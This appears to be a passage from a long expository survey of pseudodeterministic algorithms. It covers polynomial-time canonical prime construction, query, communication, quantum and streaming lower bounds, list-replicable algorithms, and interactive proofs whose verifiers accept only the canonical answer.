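Dhiraj Holden's *A Note on Unconditional Subexponential-Time Pseudo-deterministic Algorithms for BPP Search Problems* extends the approach to all search problems whose answers an efficient randomized algorithm can find and check. The running time is a little more than half-exponential (a half-exponential function becomes exponential when applied twice), which is less than 2^(n^ε). However, the guarantee holds only on average. If an efficient process generates the inputs, the algorithm returns a canonical answer with high probability, again at infinitely many lengths, but it may fail on rare inputs that an adversary could look for. The prime problem has only one input per length, so averaging over inputs makes no difference there.

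### Polynomial time, for any common and checkable object

Chen and colleagues brought the time down to polynomial in 2023. Their theorem covers every property of strings that is dense, meaning that at least a 1/n^ρ share of the n-bit strings has it for some constant ρ, and that a deterministic algorithm can check in polynomial time. Primes qualify, and so do primes that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4. For each such property there is a polynomial-time randomized algorithm B, together with one chosen string x_n for every length n, such that:

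- at every length, B outputs something other than x_n or the failure symbol ⊥ with probability at most 2^(−n);
- at infinitely many lengths, B outputs x_n with probability at least 1 − 2^(−n).

The 2017 argument could not reach polynomial time by itself. Its pseudorandom list depended on the hardness of one special problem, so when the list took too long to compute, one could not apply the argument again to that computation. Chen and Tell removed this limitation in 2021 with a construction that works on almost any computation, including a search for primes.

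### Win or improve

The new proof starts from the slowest possible search. Let H₀ be the list of all strings of some length n₀. A brute-force search through H₀ returns the first prime in it, and this prime is canonical because the search flips no coins, but the search takes about 2^(n₀) steps. Chen and Tell's construction converts the record of that search into a new list, H₁, of longer strings with n₁ = n₀^β bits, where β is a constant above 1. Producing H₁ takes time polynomial in the time of the original search. Ren and Williams (2026), in *Near-Maximum Circuit Lower Bounds for Exponential Time with Merlin-Arthur Queries*, label the two possible outcomes "win" and "improve":

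- **Win.** H₁ contains no prime. A randomized algorithm can then reproduce the result of the original search in polynomial time, which gives a canonical prime of length n₀.
- **Improve.** H₁ contains a prime. Searching H₁ then gives a canonical prime of length n₁. This still takes time exponential in n₀, but n₁ is much larger than n₀, so the search is faster relative to the length of its answer. The construction now starts again from the search through H₁.

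If H₁ contains no primes, that fact can help rerun the search. The construction encodes the record of the search as a series of polynomials, one for each layer of the computation, and builds the strings in H₁ from their values. Random strings would include primes at the usual rate, so a primality test can distinguish a list with none from random strings. A learning procedure can use that test to find a small circuit for each polynomial from a modest number of its values. It computes the values of the first polynomial directly. The circuit for each layer then supplies the values needed to learn the next, and the last layer contains the output of the search.

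The time this takes depends mainly on the number of layers and hardly on the total number of steps. A brute-force search takes exponentially many steps but has few layers, because it can test all the candidates in parallel. The learning procedure is randomized, but the polynomials are fixed, so every successful run ends with the same prime.

Repeating the construction works because the lengths grow faster than the running times. If one round raises the time T to a constant power α, Chen and colleagues set β = 2α. Each round then halves the exponent when T is written as a power of the current length n. The table shows a chain that starts at 1,024 bits, with α = 2 for illustration.

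| Round | Length in bits | Steps to search the list | Steps as a power of the length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2^10 = 1,024 | 2^1,024 | n^102.4 |
| 1 | 2^40 | 2^2,048 | n^51.2 |
| 2 | 2^160 | 2^4,096 | n^25.6 |
| 3 | 2^640 | 2^8,192 | n^12.8 |
| 4 | 2^2,560 | 2^16,384 | n^6.4 |
| 5 | 2^10,240 | 2^32,768 | n^3.2 |
| 6 | 2^40,960 | 2^65,536 | n^1.6 |

After about log₂(n₀/log₂ n₀) rounds, searching the list takes polynomial time. If the final list contains a prime, the algorithm succeeds at the final length by searching it. Otherwise, since H₀ contains primes, some list in the chain with a prime comes directly before one without, and the algorithm succeeds at the length of the list with the prime. Each chain therefore has at least one length that works, and starting new chains at ever larger lengths gives infinitely many.

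The original Chen–Tell construction would have given only quasi-polynomial time, in which the exponent grows slowly with n, because its lists become too long when the strings are short compared with the running time. Chen and colleagues replaced its generator with one by Shaltiel and Umans that produces shorter lists. The new generator's learning procedure needs a particular matrix that takes too long to find, so they computed a small set of matrices that contains at least one suitable matrix, tried them all, and kept a circuit that agrees with the polynomial at random points.

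### Which lengths succeed

The proof guarantees that at least one of the seven lengths in the example above succeeds, but it doesn't identify which. Checking whether 1,024 bits is a successful length would require determining whether a list of strings of 2^40 bits each contains a prime, and producing that list takes about 2^2,048 steps. A single prime with 2^40 bits would fill 137 gigabytes, and one with 2^160 bits, about 10^48, would not fit on any conceivable computer. The last length in the chain is itself a number with more than 12,000 decimal digits.

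A user who needs a 1,024-bit prime therefore has no assurance that the algorithm will produce one, and it may return ⊥ on every attempt. But the first part of the theorem holds at every length. Apart from an error probability of 2^(−1,024), the algorithm returns either the canonical prime or ⊥, so two users who both get a prime get the same one.

Chen and colleagues note that using a different primality test, or even changing the program for the same test, may change the canonical prime, because the lists come from the record of a search that includes the test.

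Oded Goldreich wrote in his comments on the paper that it "almost solves the problem"; his only reservation was that the result is restricted to infinitely many lengths. In Quanta Magazine's *How to Build a Big Prime Number*, Ofer Grossman called this restriction a "small caveat" that would be good to remove. In complexity theory, the result replaced a subexponential bound with a polynomial one. But for someone who needs a prime of one fixed length, the upward search from 2^(n−1) is more useful, even though it has no proven time limit. Once it stops, it has found the smallest prime of that length, whether or not Cramér's conjecture is true. Researchers widely expect that some deterministic method is fast at every length, and a 2023 post on Computational Complexity, a blog by Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, called its existence almost sure.

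### The method after primes

Ren and Williams applied the same iteration in July 2026 to finding functions that need large circuits. Almost every yes/no function of n bits needs a circuit with about 2^n/n gates, because there are too few smaller circuits to compute more than a tiny fraction of these functions. As with primes, such functions are common and the difficulty is in singling one out. A canonical answer is essential here because proving that a complexity class contains a hard function requires an algorithm that computes one particular function. An algorithm that produced the values of a different hard function in each run would not compute any of them.

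Nobody knows a fast test for whether a function is hard, so Ren and Williams let their exponential-time algorithm query an oracle for Merlin–Arthur problems, in which a prover sends a single message and a randomized verifier checks it. These are promise problems, so Ren and Williams make sure that the algorithm asks only questions that keep the promise, and its output cannot vary. Their result covers infinitely many lengths, but not necessarily all. The algorithm also receives one bit of advice that it does not have to compute. This bit depends only on the length and can mark the lengths that work.

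Goldberg, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetry and Complexity of Nondeterministic Computations*, used iterative constructions to study programs that may guess. They measure the difficulty of describing a string x as the length of a program plus the logarithm of its running time, and a program counts as a description of x only if every sequence of guesses makes it output x or fail. Using iterative constructions of strings that have no short description of this kind, they proved new lower bounds on the difficulty of estimating this measure. One of the constructions, in an appendix, again works at infinitely many lengths and uses advice.

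For one related problem, Range Avoidance, researchers have removed the restriction on lengths. The input is a circuit with n input bits and n + 1 output bits, and the task is to find an output string that the circuit never produces. At least half of all (n + 1)-bit strings qualify. Chen, Hirahara and Ren had a pseudodeterministic algorithm that used an NP oracle and one bit of advice and worked at infinitely many lengths. Li then found an algorithm that gives a single fixed answer at every length. According to *Solve Range Avoidance in FP^NP*, this was still the best known result in August 2026. Li's algorithm relies on a polynomial-time judge that reads messages from two competing provers, so it doesn't carry over to primes, where the algorithm has to work alone.

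As of early December 2026, the prime problem for all lengths still appears to be open. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) describes OpenAI's October release of 722 mathematical manuscripts and highlights, among other results, a proof that randomness adds no power to algorithms with logarithmic memory. That theorem doesn't settle the prime problem, because an algorithm with so little memory cannot store the n-bit number it is testing. A proof that P = NP would settle it, because the question "is there a prime between a and b?" is in NP, and about n such questions would locate the smallest n-bit prime. But P versus NP was still unresolved on 3 December, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, and most researchers expect the two classes to differ.

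Dixon and colleagues showed that a general method for getting the same answer every time, for any search problem whose answers can be found and checked efficiently, would also prove that randomized algorithms can decide more questions when given more time. In September 2026, *Consequences of Polylogarithmic Membership Comparability for SAT* (2026) still needed either advice or an unproved assumption to reach that conclusion. A method for primes alone might be easier to find, since it would not have to handle every such problem.

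## When one consistent answer costs more than any valid answer

Nobody has proved that an ordinary computer needs much longer to find a canonical answer than to find some valid answer, at least when valid answers are easy to check. As Goldreich and colleagues point out, such a proof would also have to show that randomness gives polynomial-time algorithms extra power, which is still an open question. Complexity theorists can prove a gap in simpler models that count only one resource. That resource can be the input bits an algorithm reads, the bits two parties exchange, or the memory an algorithm uses while data streams past.

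### One sampled bit against a ninth of the input

Suppose an algorithm must return 1 if a 900-bit input has at least 600 ones and 0 if it has at most 300. Either answer is valid for inputs in between. The query model measures an algorithm by the number of bits it reads. A randomized algorithm can solve this task by reading one bit at a random position and returning it, which is correct with probability at least 2/3 whenever only one answer is valid. Göös and colleagues start from this task and ask what the algorithm does on the inputs in between. If the input has 450 ones, the algorithm returns 0 in half of its runs and 1 in the rest. Taking a majority vote over more samples does not make the answer consistent.

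A pseudodeterministic algorithm has to settle on 0 or 1 for those inputs too. Its designer can choose the rule, but every rule is hard to compute. Among all the inputs that the algorithm answers with 0, take one with the most ones. It has at most 599 ones, because 600 would require the answer 1, so it has at least 301 zeros. Keep its ones fixed and let the other positions vary. If they all stay 0, the answer is 0. If any of them becomes 1, the input has more ones than any input with answer 0, so the answer must be 1. On these inputs, the algorithm is therefore computing the OR of at least 301 bits, which requires detecting even a single 1 among them.

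That takes many reads. Suppose the algorithm reads at most q of the m varying bits. When all of them are 0, it answers 1 with probability at most 1/3. If we change one of them, chosen at random, to 1, the algorithm can react only if it reads that bit, which happens with probability at most q/m. It therefore answers 1 with probability at most 1/3 + q/m on average, but it must do so with probability at least 2/3, so q is at least m/3. With 900 bits, that means at least 101 reads instead of one, and with n bits, more than n/9.

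Suppose the algorithm answers every in-between input with that input's first bit. Reading the first bit takes one query, but the algorithm also needs queries to check that the input is in between. For example, if an input has 599 ones and its first bit is 0, the answer is 0, but changing any 0 to a 1 makes the answer 1.

Estimating the number of ones to within n/10 is just as hard. A constant number of samples gives a valid estimate, but Goldreich and colleagues proved that a pseudodeterministic algorithm has to read at least n/4 bits. The proof starts from the all-zeros string and turns zeros into ones, one at a time, always choosing a change that leaves the algorithm's estimate the same. This has to stop before the string has n/4 ones, because no estimate is within n/10 of both 0 and n/4. More than 3n/4 zeros then remain, and changing any one of them alters the estimate. The algorithm has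 to read each of those positions with probability at least 1/3, or it would miss the change too often.

### Hardly better than no randomness

The same reasoning shows that, in this model, requiring consistency removes most of the benefit of randomness. If an algorithm reads at most q positions, chosen before it sees any bits, then at most 3q positions have a probability of 1/3 or more of being read. If two inputs agree on those positions, we can turn one into the other by changing one bit at a time, and each changed bit is read with probability less than 1/3. Each change therefore alters the probability of any output by less than 1/3, so the canonical answer, which had probability at least 2/3, still has more than 1/3. No other answer can then reach 2/3, and since every input has a canonical answer, the canonical answer must stay the same. A deterministic algorithm can therefore read just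 those 3q positions, fill in the rest arbitrarily and work out the canonical answer.

Algorithms that choose each read based on earlier ones can gain more, but the gain is at most polynomial. Goldreich and colleagues showed that if such an algorithm solves a problem pseudodeterministically with q queries, a deterministic one can solve it with about q⁴. *Query Complexity of Search Problems* (Chattopadhyay, Dahiya and Mahajan, 2023) lowered this to about q³. Both results require the algorithm to handle every possible input.

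Pseudodeterministic algorithms can do much better when the inputs come in well-separated groups. If the share of ones always lies within 1/30 of a multiple of 1/10, rounding an estimate from a constant number of samples gives the same answer almost every time, because no input is near a rounding boundary. Goldreich and colleagues also consider a huge graph made from a small one by replacing each vertex with a large cluster of copies. A modest random sample of vertices is enough to recover the small graph, so the algorithm can answer questions about it consistently. The sample size depends on the number and relative size of the clusters, not on the size of the huge graph. A deterministic algorithm may have to examine a constant fraction of all the vertices to find one from every cluster.

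### Finding a 1 when half the bits are ones

The bounds above concern estimates, which take many reads to confirm. Consistency can require many reads even when a single read confirms an answer. In the problem FIND1, at least half of the n bits are 1s, and the task is to find the position of a 1. A random position works with probability at least 1/2, so random guessing takes at most two reads on average. Goldwasser, Impagliazzo and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Pseudo-Deterministic Query Complexity of NP Search Problems* that a pseudodeterministic algorithm needs at least a constant times √n reads.

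In the query model, a consistent way to solve FIND1 gives a consistent way to solve any other search problem that a randomized algorithm solves with few queries and whose answers take few queries to check. Each such problem has a list of coin-flip sequences, about as many as the input has bits, such that on every input most of them lead the algorithm to a valid answer. Marking each sequence 1 if it works on the given input and 0 if it fails produces an instance of FIND1. Finding the same 1 every time gives the same sequence, and so the same answer.

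Goldwasser and colleagues use this reduction in the other direction, to prove a lower bound for FIND1. They take a random logical formula with so many clauses that every assignment violates a constant share of them. The task is to find a clause that a given assignment violates, and picking clauses at random does this in a constant number of reads. But any function that maps each assignment to one particular violated clause must be complicated, because a simple one would yield a simple algebraic proof that the formula is unsatisfiable, and earlier work showed that no such proof exists. Huang's sensitivity theorem then guarantees an assignment where about √n different single-bit changes each alter the function's output, so an algorithm that computes the function has to read about √n bits.

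Classical algorithms may need more reads than this. Reading from the left until a 1 appears can take n/2 + 1 reads. In 2012, Goldreich and colleagues stated in a footnote that the number of reads must grow in proportion to n, but Goldwasser and colleagues later treated this as unproved and left open a conjecture that would imply it.

These are worst-case bounds, and typical inputs can be much easier. Let n be 2^20, about a million, and suppose the inputs come from a known distribution. Twenty random positions all contain zeros with probability at most 2^(−20), so there is some fixed list of twenty positions that all contain zeros on at most one input in a million, weighted by the distribution. An algorithm can read those positions in order, return the first 1 it finds, and read the rest of the input if there is none. It makes at most 21 reads on average and flips no coins, so its answer for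 a given input is always the same. But someone who knows the list can put zeros in all twenty positions and force the algorithm to read the rest of the input.

### Two parties and a shared question

Communication complexity counts the bits that two parties, each holding part of the input, must exchange to solve a problem. Göös and colleagues hide each bit of the Gap Majority input in a pair of short strings, one for each party, so that neither can see the bit alone. The parties can still pick a random position and reveal its bit to each other using O(log n) bits of communication, but a pseudodeterministic protocol needs at least n^c bits for some constant c > 0.

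The argument about the heaviest input does not carry over directly, because many different pairs of short strings encode the same 900 bits, and a protocol could settle on 0 for some of those pairs and 1 for others. Göös and colleagues had to adapt a longer argument by Dmitry Gavinsky, which adds about √n ones to the input at a time.

Watson (2026), in *Pseudodeterminism and MA ≠ NP^BPP in Communication Complexity*, showed that the gap remains even when the randomized protocol never gives a wrong answer. His task has a simple form in the query model. The input is promised to have at least n/3 1s in one half and none in the other, and the task is to find the half with the 1s. An algorithm can read one random position in each half. If it finds a 1, it outputs that half, which is certain to be correct. Otherwise, it outputs "don't know".

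A pseudodeterministic algorithm that reads at most n/20 bits must favour one half, say the right, even on an input with no ones, which breaks the promise. If we change a random 0 in the left half to a 1, there are at least n/6 zeros to choose from, so the algorithm reads the changed bit with probability at most 0.3. For some choice of bit, it must therefore still answer "right" with probability above 1/3. A pseudodeterministic algorithm cannot give an answer with a probability between 1/3 and 2/3, so the probability must be at least 2/3 again. The same argument applies to each further 1. Once the left half contains n/3 ones, "left" is the only correct answer, but the algorithm still answers "right".

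Watson's communication version of this argument rules out pseudodeterministic protocols that communicate 0.01√n bits or fewer, where n is the number of hidden bits. The gap is exponential, but with the constants in his proof, n must be above about a hundred billion before this bound exceeds what the protocol that may return any valid answer uses.

For a more natural task, the proven gap is very small. Two parties hold n-bit strings and want to know whether the strings differ in at least two thirds of the positions or in at most one third. A randomized protocol needs a constant number of bits of communication. Göös and colleagues conjecture that a pseudodeterministic protocol needs a number of bits proportional to n, but the best proven lower bound grows like log log n, which is 6 when n is 2^64.

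### Quantum algorithms

Quantum computers do not remove the need for extra queries either. *Pseudo-Deterministic Quantum Algorithms* (Aaronson, Gur and Li, 2026) constructs a problem that a classical randomized algorithm solves with a constant number of queries, but a pseudodeterministic quantum algorithm needs a number proportional to the input length N.

The input is m blocks of bits, where m is a constant, and the parity of each block (whether its number of ones is odd or even) gives one bit of a hidden string. The task is to output any m-bit string except the hidden one. With m = 10, a random guess is right 1,023 times out of 1,024 without reading any of the input. An algorithm that always gives the same answer for a given input has to learn something about at least one parity, and a quantum algorithm must read at least half of a block's bits to do better than guessing its parity.

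The proof relies on majority voting, which leaves the random guess's error at 1/2^m but reduces a pseudodeterministic algorithm's error to 1/2^(2m). Aaronson and colleagues showed how to turn an algorithm with such a small error into one that predicts a parity slightly better than chance, and predicting a parity that well requires many reads.

The gap cannot be this large for problems with checkable answers. A quantum algorithm can find the first 1 in a string with about √N queries by combining binary search with Grover's search. Since FIND1 represents all such problems, a pseudodeterministic quantum algorithm needs at most about √N times as many queries as finding and checking any valid answer. The 2021 lower bound for FIND1 also applies to quantum algorithms, so √N is the exact order for that problem.

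In one contrived problem, quantum algorithms need exponentially fewer queries than classical ones to give a consistent answer. The task is to estimate the number of ones in a string, and Aaronson and colleagues hide one valid estimate inside a second puzzle that only quantum computers solve quickly. A pseudodeterministic quantum algorithm finds that estimate with O(log N) queries, while every pseudodeterministic classical algorithm needs at least a constant times √N.

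The difficulty of giving consistent answers is also useful for certifying randomness. If a quantum device quickly solves a problem that no fast pseudodeterministic algorithm can solve, its answers must vary between runs, so a user can be sure, without trusting the device, that it produces some real randomness.

### Counting with seven bits

Memory is scarce when an algorithm sees a long stream of items once and cannot store them. An exact counter that can reach 2^64 needs about 64 bits. In 1978 Robert Morris found a way to count approximately with far fewer, by storing only the approximate logarithm of the count and increasing it with a probability that shrinks as it grows. The stored number stays near 64 or below, so about seven bits are enough. But two runs on the same stream may return different answers, such as 2^30 and 2^29, as Grossman, Gupta and Sellke (2023) note in *Tight Space Lower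 Bound for Pseudo-Deterministic Approximate Counting*.

A pseudodeterministic algorithm provably needs memory proportional to log N to count up to N approximately. An exact counter uses the same amount up to a constant factor, so requiring a consistent answer removes the exponential memory saving of randomized approximate counting. *Lower Bounds for Pseudo-Deterministic Counting in a Stream* (2023) independently proved a weaker bound, proportional to √(log N / log log N).

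The bound holds even for the easier question of whether the stream had at most N items or at least 10N. A randomized algorithm can answer this with one bit of memory. The bit starts as 1, and each item switches it to 0 for good with probability 1/(3N). The probability that it is still 1 is about 0.72 after N items and about 0.04 after 10N items. It falls smoothly in between and is about 0.51 after 2N items, so two runs on such a stream often disagree.

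A pseudodeterministic algorithm would need the probability to jump from at least 2/3 to at most 1/3 when a single item arrives. Grossman and colleagues showed that with too little memory this cannot happen at the right time. Over a suitable stretch of the stream, an algorithm with few memory states behaves like a random choice among clocks that run in cycles of different lengths. When the clocks drift out of step, their average output falls between the two thresholds.

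Not every streaming problem has this cost. Kenneth-Mordoch's minimum-cut algorithm, for example, avoids it on unweighted graphs.

### Allowing a few answers

Allowing a few answers instead of one sometimes restores the lost efficiency. Goldreich calls an algorithm k-pseudodeterministic if every input with a valid answer has a list of at most k valid answers, and the output is on the list with probability at least (k + 1)/(k + 2). For k = 1 this is the usual 2/3. For k = 2 it is 3/4, so one of the two listed answers appears with probability at least 3/8, while each invalid answer appears with probability at most 1/4. Repeated runs can therefore still separate valid answers from invalid ones.

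Suppose a function assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each string of n bits. An algorithm can estimate the function's average to within ε using O(1/ε²) samples if it may return either of two answers, since rounding a good estimate gives one of two neighbouring grid points. If it must return the same answer on almost every run, the number of samples it needs grows exponentially in n.

A list of k answers leaves log₂(k) bits of freedom, so this exponential saving leaves one bit. This assumes fair coin flips, because someone who could choose the flips could also pick one of the rare sequences whose output is not on the list.

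The freedom can add up over several questions. If an algorithm estimates ten averages and rounds each separately, it can produce up to 2^10 = 1,024 combinations of answers, which is ten bits of freedom. Goldreich reduces this to eleven combinations, or about 3.5 bits, by adding the same small random shift to all ten estimates before rounding. As the shift grows from zero to half a grid step, each estimate crosses a rounding boundary at most once, and always in the same order, so the rounded results can change at most ten times. For a hundred averages, the same method leaves 6.7 bits instead of 100.

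The method extends to any t questions with k allowed answers each, leaving t(k − 1) + 1 possible combinations instead of k^t. Ten questions with four allowed answers each have 31 combinations instead of about a million. But all the questions have to be fixed in advance. If each question could depend on the previous answers, a similar result would give an efficient algorithm with only polynomially many possible answers for every checkable search problem that randomized algorithms solve efficiently, which nobody has achieved.

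The smallest possible list for estimating the biases of d coins from tosses has d + 1 estimates. *List and Certificate Complexities in Replicable Learning* (2023) proves that no algorithm can use a shorter list, however many times it tosses the coins. Even for one coin, a single canonical estimate isn't enough, because it would have to change at some point as the bias moves from 0 to 1, and coins just on either side of that point are almost impossible to tell apart.

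Algorithms with shorter lists of allowed answers also need more tosses. In *The Price of List Replicability* (2026), an algorithm with k allowed answers uses a number of tosses proportional to 1/log²(k), so squaring k cuts the number of tosses to a quarter.

### Why ordinary computers may escape

All these lower bounds depend on limited access to the input. An ordinary computer can read all 900 bits, count the ones and give the same answer every time, in time proportional to the input's length. The query bounds matter when the string is too long to read, such as the list of a circuit's outputs on all 2^n of its inputs. In that case, they apply to algorithms that only run the circuit on chosen inputs, not to algorithms that also examine its gates.

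The work on primes shows that using the record of a test's computation, and not just its answers, can make it easier to find one consistent answer. Consider any property that at least half of all n-bit strings have. By the bound for FIND1, an algorithm that can only test whether particular strings have the property needs about 2^(n/2) tests in the worst case to find the same one every time. But when the property has a fast deterministic test, the algorithm by Chen and colleagues does this in polynomial time for infinitely many n by using the record of the test's computation.

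Goldreich also showed that, on ordinary computers, if every problem that can be solved efficiently with two allowed answers could also be solved efficiently with one, then so could every search problem whose answers can be found and checked efficiently. The gap between one and two answers is provably exponential in the query model, but on ordinary computers it would disappear under the standard assumptions that suggest P = BPP.

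## Proofs that let a verifier accept only one answer

A prover with unlimited computing power can find the canonical answer for the verifier, but it may try to get the verifier to accept a different valid answer. Goldwasser, Grossman and Holden's 2017 definition specifies what the verifier must guarantee against such a prover.

### Three conditions

As for algorithms, the definition starts with a function s that fixes the canonical answer s(x). Let (P, V)(x) be the output of verifier V after it exchanges messages about x with prover P. V runs in polynomial time and can flip coins, and the probabilities below are over those coins. Goldwasser and colleagues set three conditions:

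- Canonical completeness: if x has a valid answer, there is a prover P with Pr[(P, V)(x) = s(x)] ≥ 2/3.
- Canonical soundness: if x has a valid answer, every prover P′ has Pr[(P′, V)(x) is s(x) or ⊥] ≥ 2/3.
- Standard soundness: if x has no valid answer, every prover P′ has Pr[(P′, V)(x) = ⊥] ≥ 2/3.

An ordinary interactive proof for a search problem allows any member of R(x) in place of s(x) in the first two conditions. In the two-squares example, this allows eight answers instead of one.

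The definition also needs completeness, because a verifier that rejected everything would satisfy both soundness conditions. Standard soundness is automatic when V can check answers itself, as with isomorphisms, because V rejects invalid answers. Canonical soundness is harder because every valid answer passes that check.

Under these conditions a dishonest prover may still succeed in a third of exchanges. V can make this much rarer by repeating the exchange many times in sequence and outputting an answer only if more than half of the runs produce it.

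The definition doesn't fix how often V accepts. A prover might send the canonical answer with a flawed proof, and the definition allows V to output s(x) in half of its runs and ⊥ in the rest. A stricter definition could require V to accept each possible message either almost always or almost never. Watson studied this requirement for yes/no problems in two-party communication and proved that some problems with short one-message proofs have no short ones that meet it. For polynomial-time verifiers, standard assumptions imply that the requirement makes no difference.

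### Messages and coins

Goldwasser and colleagues define a class of search problems for each common type of proof. In the class names, M stands for Merlin, the prover, and A stands for Arthur, the verifier. The letters appear in the order in which the two act.

| Class | Messages | Verifier's coins |
|---|---|---|
| psdNP | one, from the prover | none, so no error is allowed |
| psdMA | one, from the prover | flipped after the message arrives |
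| psdAM | a constant number, which two can always replace | flipped before the prover's last message |
| psdIP | up to a polynomial number | flipped throughout |

Finding a prime factor of a number is in psdNP. The number 1001 has three prime factors, 7, 11 and 13, and a prover asked for only one of them can choose which to send. To remove that choice, the verifier requires the complete prime factorization and outputs the smallest factor. It checks that each factor is prime, which takes polynomial time without randomness, and that the factors multiply to 1001. If the prover leaves out 7, the product is 143 and the verifier rejects. The verifier can therefore detect a missing factor, whereas it can't tell whether a list of isomorphisms is complete.

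The order of coins and messages matters because a psdAM prover sees random bits before it replies, while a psdMA prover must choose its message first. Suppose there are 10,000 misleading messages and each works for one random string in 1,000. A psdMA prover then succeeds with probability 1/1,000, but the 10,000 messages may together cover every random string, so a psdAM prover could always find one that works. Canonical soundness for psdAM therefore requires that for at least two thirds of the random strings, *no* message leads to a wrong answer. Repeating the test with fresh coins can push each message's chance of working far below 1/10,000, so that for most random strings none of them works. Every psdMA problem is therefore also in psdAM.

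### Ruling out everything earlier

Most problems lack a built-in completeness check like multiplying the factors together. A general approach is for the prover to send the lexicographically first valid answer and then prove that no earlier one exists.

Suppose an input has exactly three valid answers, 0110, 1001 and 1010. The canonical answer is 0110, the first in dictionary order. Six four-bit strings come before it, four beginning with 00 and two with 010. The verifier therefore needs two proofs instead of six, one that no valid answer begins with 00 and one that none begins with 010.

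In general, the prover needs one proof for every 1 in the answer it sends. It takes the part of the answer before that 1, adds a 0, and shows that no valid answer begins with the result. A hundred-bit answer therefore needs at most a hundred proofs, even if 2^99 strings come before it. If the prover sends one of the other valid answers in the example, it has to prove something false:

| Answer sent | What the prover has to prove | False claims |
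|---|---|---|
| 0110 | no answer begins with 00 or with 010 | none |
| 1001 | no answer begins with 0 or with 1000 | 0110 begins with 0 |
| 1010 | no answer begins with 0 or with 100 | 0110 begins with 0, and 1001 begins with 100 |

To pass off any valid answer y other than s(x), the prover must prove a false claim. At the first position where the two differ, s(x) has a 0 and y has a 1, because s(x) comes earlier in lexicographic order. The prover must therefore show that no valid answer begins with the shared part followed by 0, which is false because s(x) does. If the verifier accepts a false claim with probability at most ε, it accepts y with probability at most ε, however many proofs the recipe requires.

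This method works whenever the prover can prove these nonexistence claims. For NP problems such as satisfiability, nobody knows how to prove them with short, directly checkable evidence.

### Many rounds are enough for every NP problem

Interaction can replace that evidence. Goldwasser and colleagues note that the sumcheck protocol, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan developed around 1990, lets a prover show that an answer is the lexicographically first one. The protocol proves statements about sums, and here the sum is the number of valid answers.

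The verifier first turns the test for valid answers into a polynomial f that equals 1 at each valid answer and 0 at every other bit string. If the test is a logical formula, it can do this by replacing "a and b" with ab and "not a" with 1 − a. The verifier can evaluate f at any numbers, not just 0 and 1. All arithmetic is modulo a prime p larger than the number of strings, so a positive count of valid answers can't become 0.

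In the example, suppose that a dishonest prover sends 1001. It then has to show that the number of valid answers beginning with 0 is zero, although it is one. For strings that begin with 0, f is x₂·x₃·(1 − x₄), which equals 1 only at 0110. The exchange goes as follows:

1. The verifier asks for the polynomial in x₂ that results from adding up f over all four settings of x₃ and x₄. The correct reply is x₂. Its values at 0 and 1 add up to 1, which would contradict the prover's claim, so the prover has to send something else, such as 2x₂ − 1, whose values add up to 0.
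2. The verifier picks a random number r and puts it in place of x₂. The correct sum is now r, but the prover's polynomial gives 2r − 1. These are equal only if r = 1, which has probability 1/p. Otherwise the prover is committed to a new false claim, about a sum over only x₃ and x₄.
3. They do the same for x₃ and x₄. No sum is left at the end, and the verifier computes the last value of f itself and compares.

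The prover succeeds at this only if one of the three random numbers happens to favor it, which has probability at most 3/p. For a prime p near 2^61, that is about one in 10^18. With n variables, there are up to n rounds, and the polynomials may have a higher degree, but a large enough p still makes the error probability negligible.

Goldwasser and colleagues derive the same result from a more general theorem, IP = PSPACE, whose proof Shamir completed. IP is the class of yes/no questions with interactive proofs of polynomially many rounds. Finding the first valid answer takes little memory, just like finding the smallest prime, so the question "is y the first valid answer to x?" is in PSPACE and therefore has an interactive proof. The prover sends y, the two parties run that proof, and the verifier outputs y if it accepts. Goldwasser and colleagues write this result as psdIP = IP.

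The theorem puts no limit on the honest prover's work. To verify a computation that uses S bits of memory, the original protocol needs a prover that runs for about 2^(S log S) steps, according to *Efficiently Batching Unambiguous Interactive Proofs* (Berger, Goyal and colleagues, 2025). The number of rounds also grows with S. *Constant-Round Interactive Proofs for Delegating Computation* (Reingold, Rothblum and Rothblum, 2020) points out that rounds are slow when two machines communicate over a network with delays.

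The rounds of the sumcheck protocol are hard to merge because the verifier must keep each random number secret until the prover has sent its polynomial. Suppose the prover in the example knew in advance that r would be 5. It could send (10x₂ − 5)/9, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 0, as its false claim requires. At x₂ = 5 this polynomial equals 5, the correct sum, so every later claim would be true and the verifier would accept 1001.

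Since a polynomial number of rounds is enough for every NP problem, Goldwasser and colleagues focused on proofs with a constant number of rounds. They found such a proof for graph isomorphism and gave strong evidence that none exists for NP-complete problems.

### Yes/no questions that have proofs either way

Gat and Goldwasser showed that pseudodeterministic algorithms reduce to yes/no questions in BPP. Goldwasser and colleagues proved a counterpart for constant-round proofs. A yes/no question is in AM if a prover can convince a verifier of every true "yes" in a constant number of rounds, and in coAM if it can do so for every true "no". For questions in both classes, the prover can prove whichever answer is correct. The theorem is this:

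*A search problem is in psdAM exactly when a deterministic polynomial-time algorithm can solve it with access to correct answers to questions in AM ∩ coAM.*

Suppose first that the problem is in psdAM. Then the question "is bit i of s(x) a 1?" is in AM ∩ coAM, because the prover and verifier can run the pseudodeterministic proof and the verifier can read bit i of the output. Canonical soundness stops any prover from proving the wrong answer. An algorithm can therefore find s(x) by asking this question for every i. An ordinary proof would not work here. If the valid answers were 0110, 1001 and 1010, a prover could show that the first bit is 0 by sending 0110 and that it is 1 by sending 1001.

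For the other direction, suppose a deterministic algorithm A solves the problem by asking m questions in AM ∩ coAM. Each question may depend on the answers to earlier ones, so proving the answers one at a time would take about m rounds. Instead, the prover runs A, sends a list of all the questions and answers, and proves all the answers in parallel. The verifier then runs A with the answers from the list, checks that A asks the listed questions, and outputs A's result.

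If the list contains false answers, every answer before the first false one is correct, so A really does ask the question it answers, and the prover has to prove a false statement. The other proofs running at the same time don't help the prover, because it could have made up the verifier's messages in them itself. The attempt fails with high probability, whatever comes later in the list.

Some problems in the theorem have a promise about their inputs, and on inputs that break it, a prover may be able to prove both "yes" and "no". If A asked about such an input, the prover could choose the answer and lead A to a different result. The theorem therefore requires that, whenever x has a valid answer, A ask only about inputs that satisfy the promise.

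The same argument shows that psdMA corresponds to questions in MA ∩ coMA, and psdNP to questions in NP ∩ coNP. It also shows that hiding the verifier's coins from the prover doesn't let constant-round proofs solve more problems, since this is already known for yes/no questions. Hiding the coins can still make the honest prover's work much easier.

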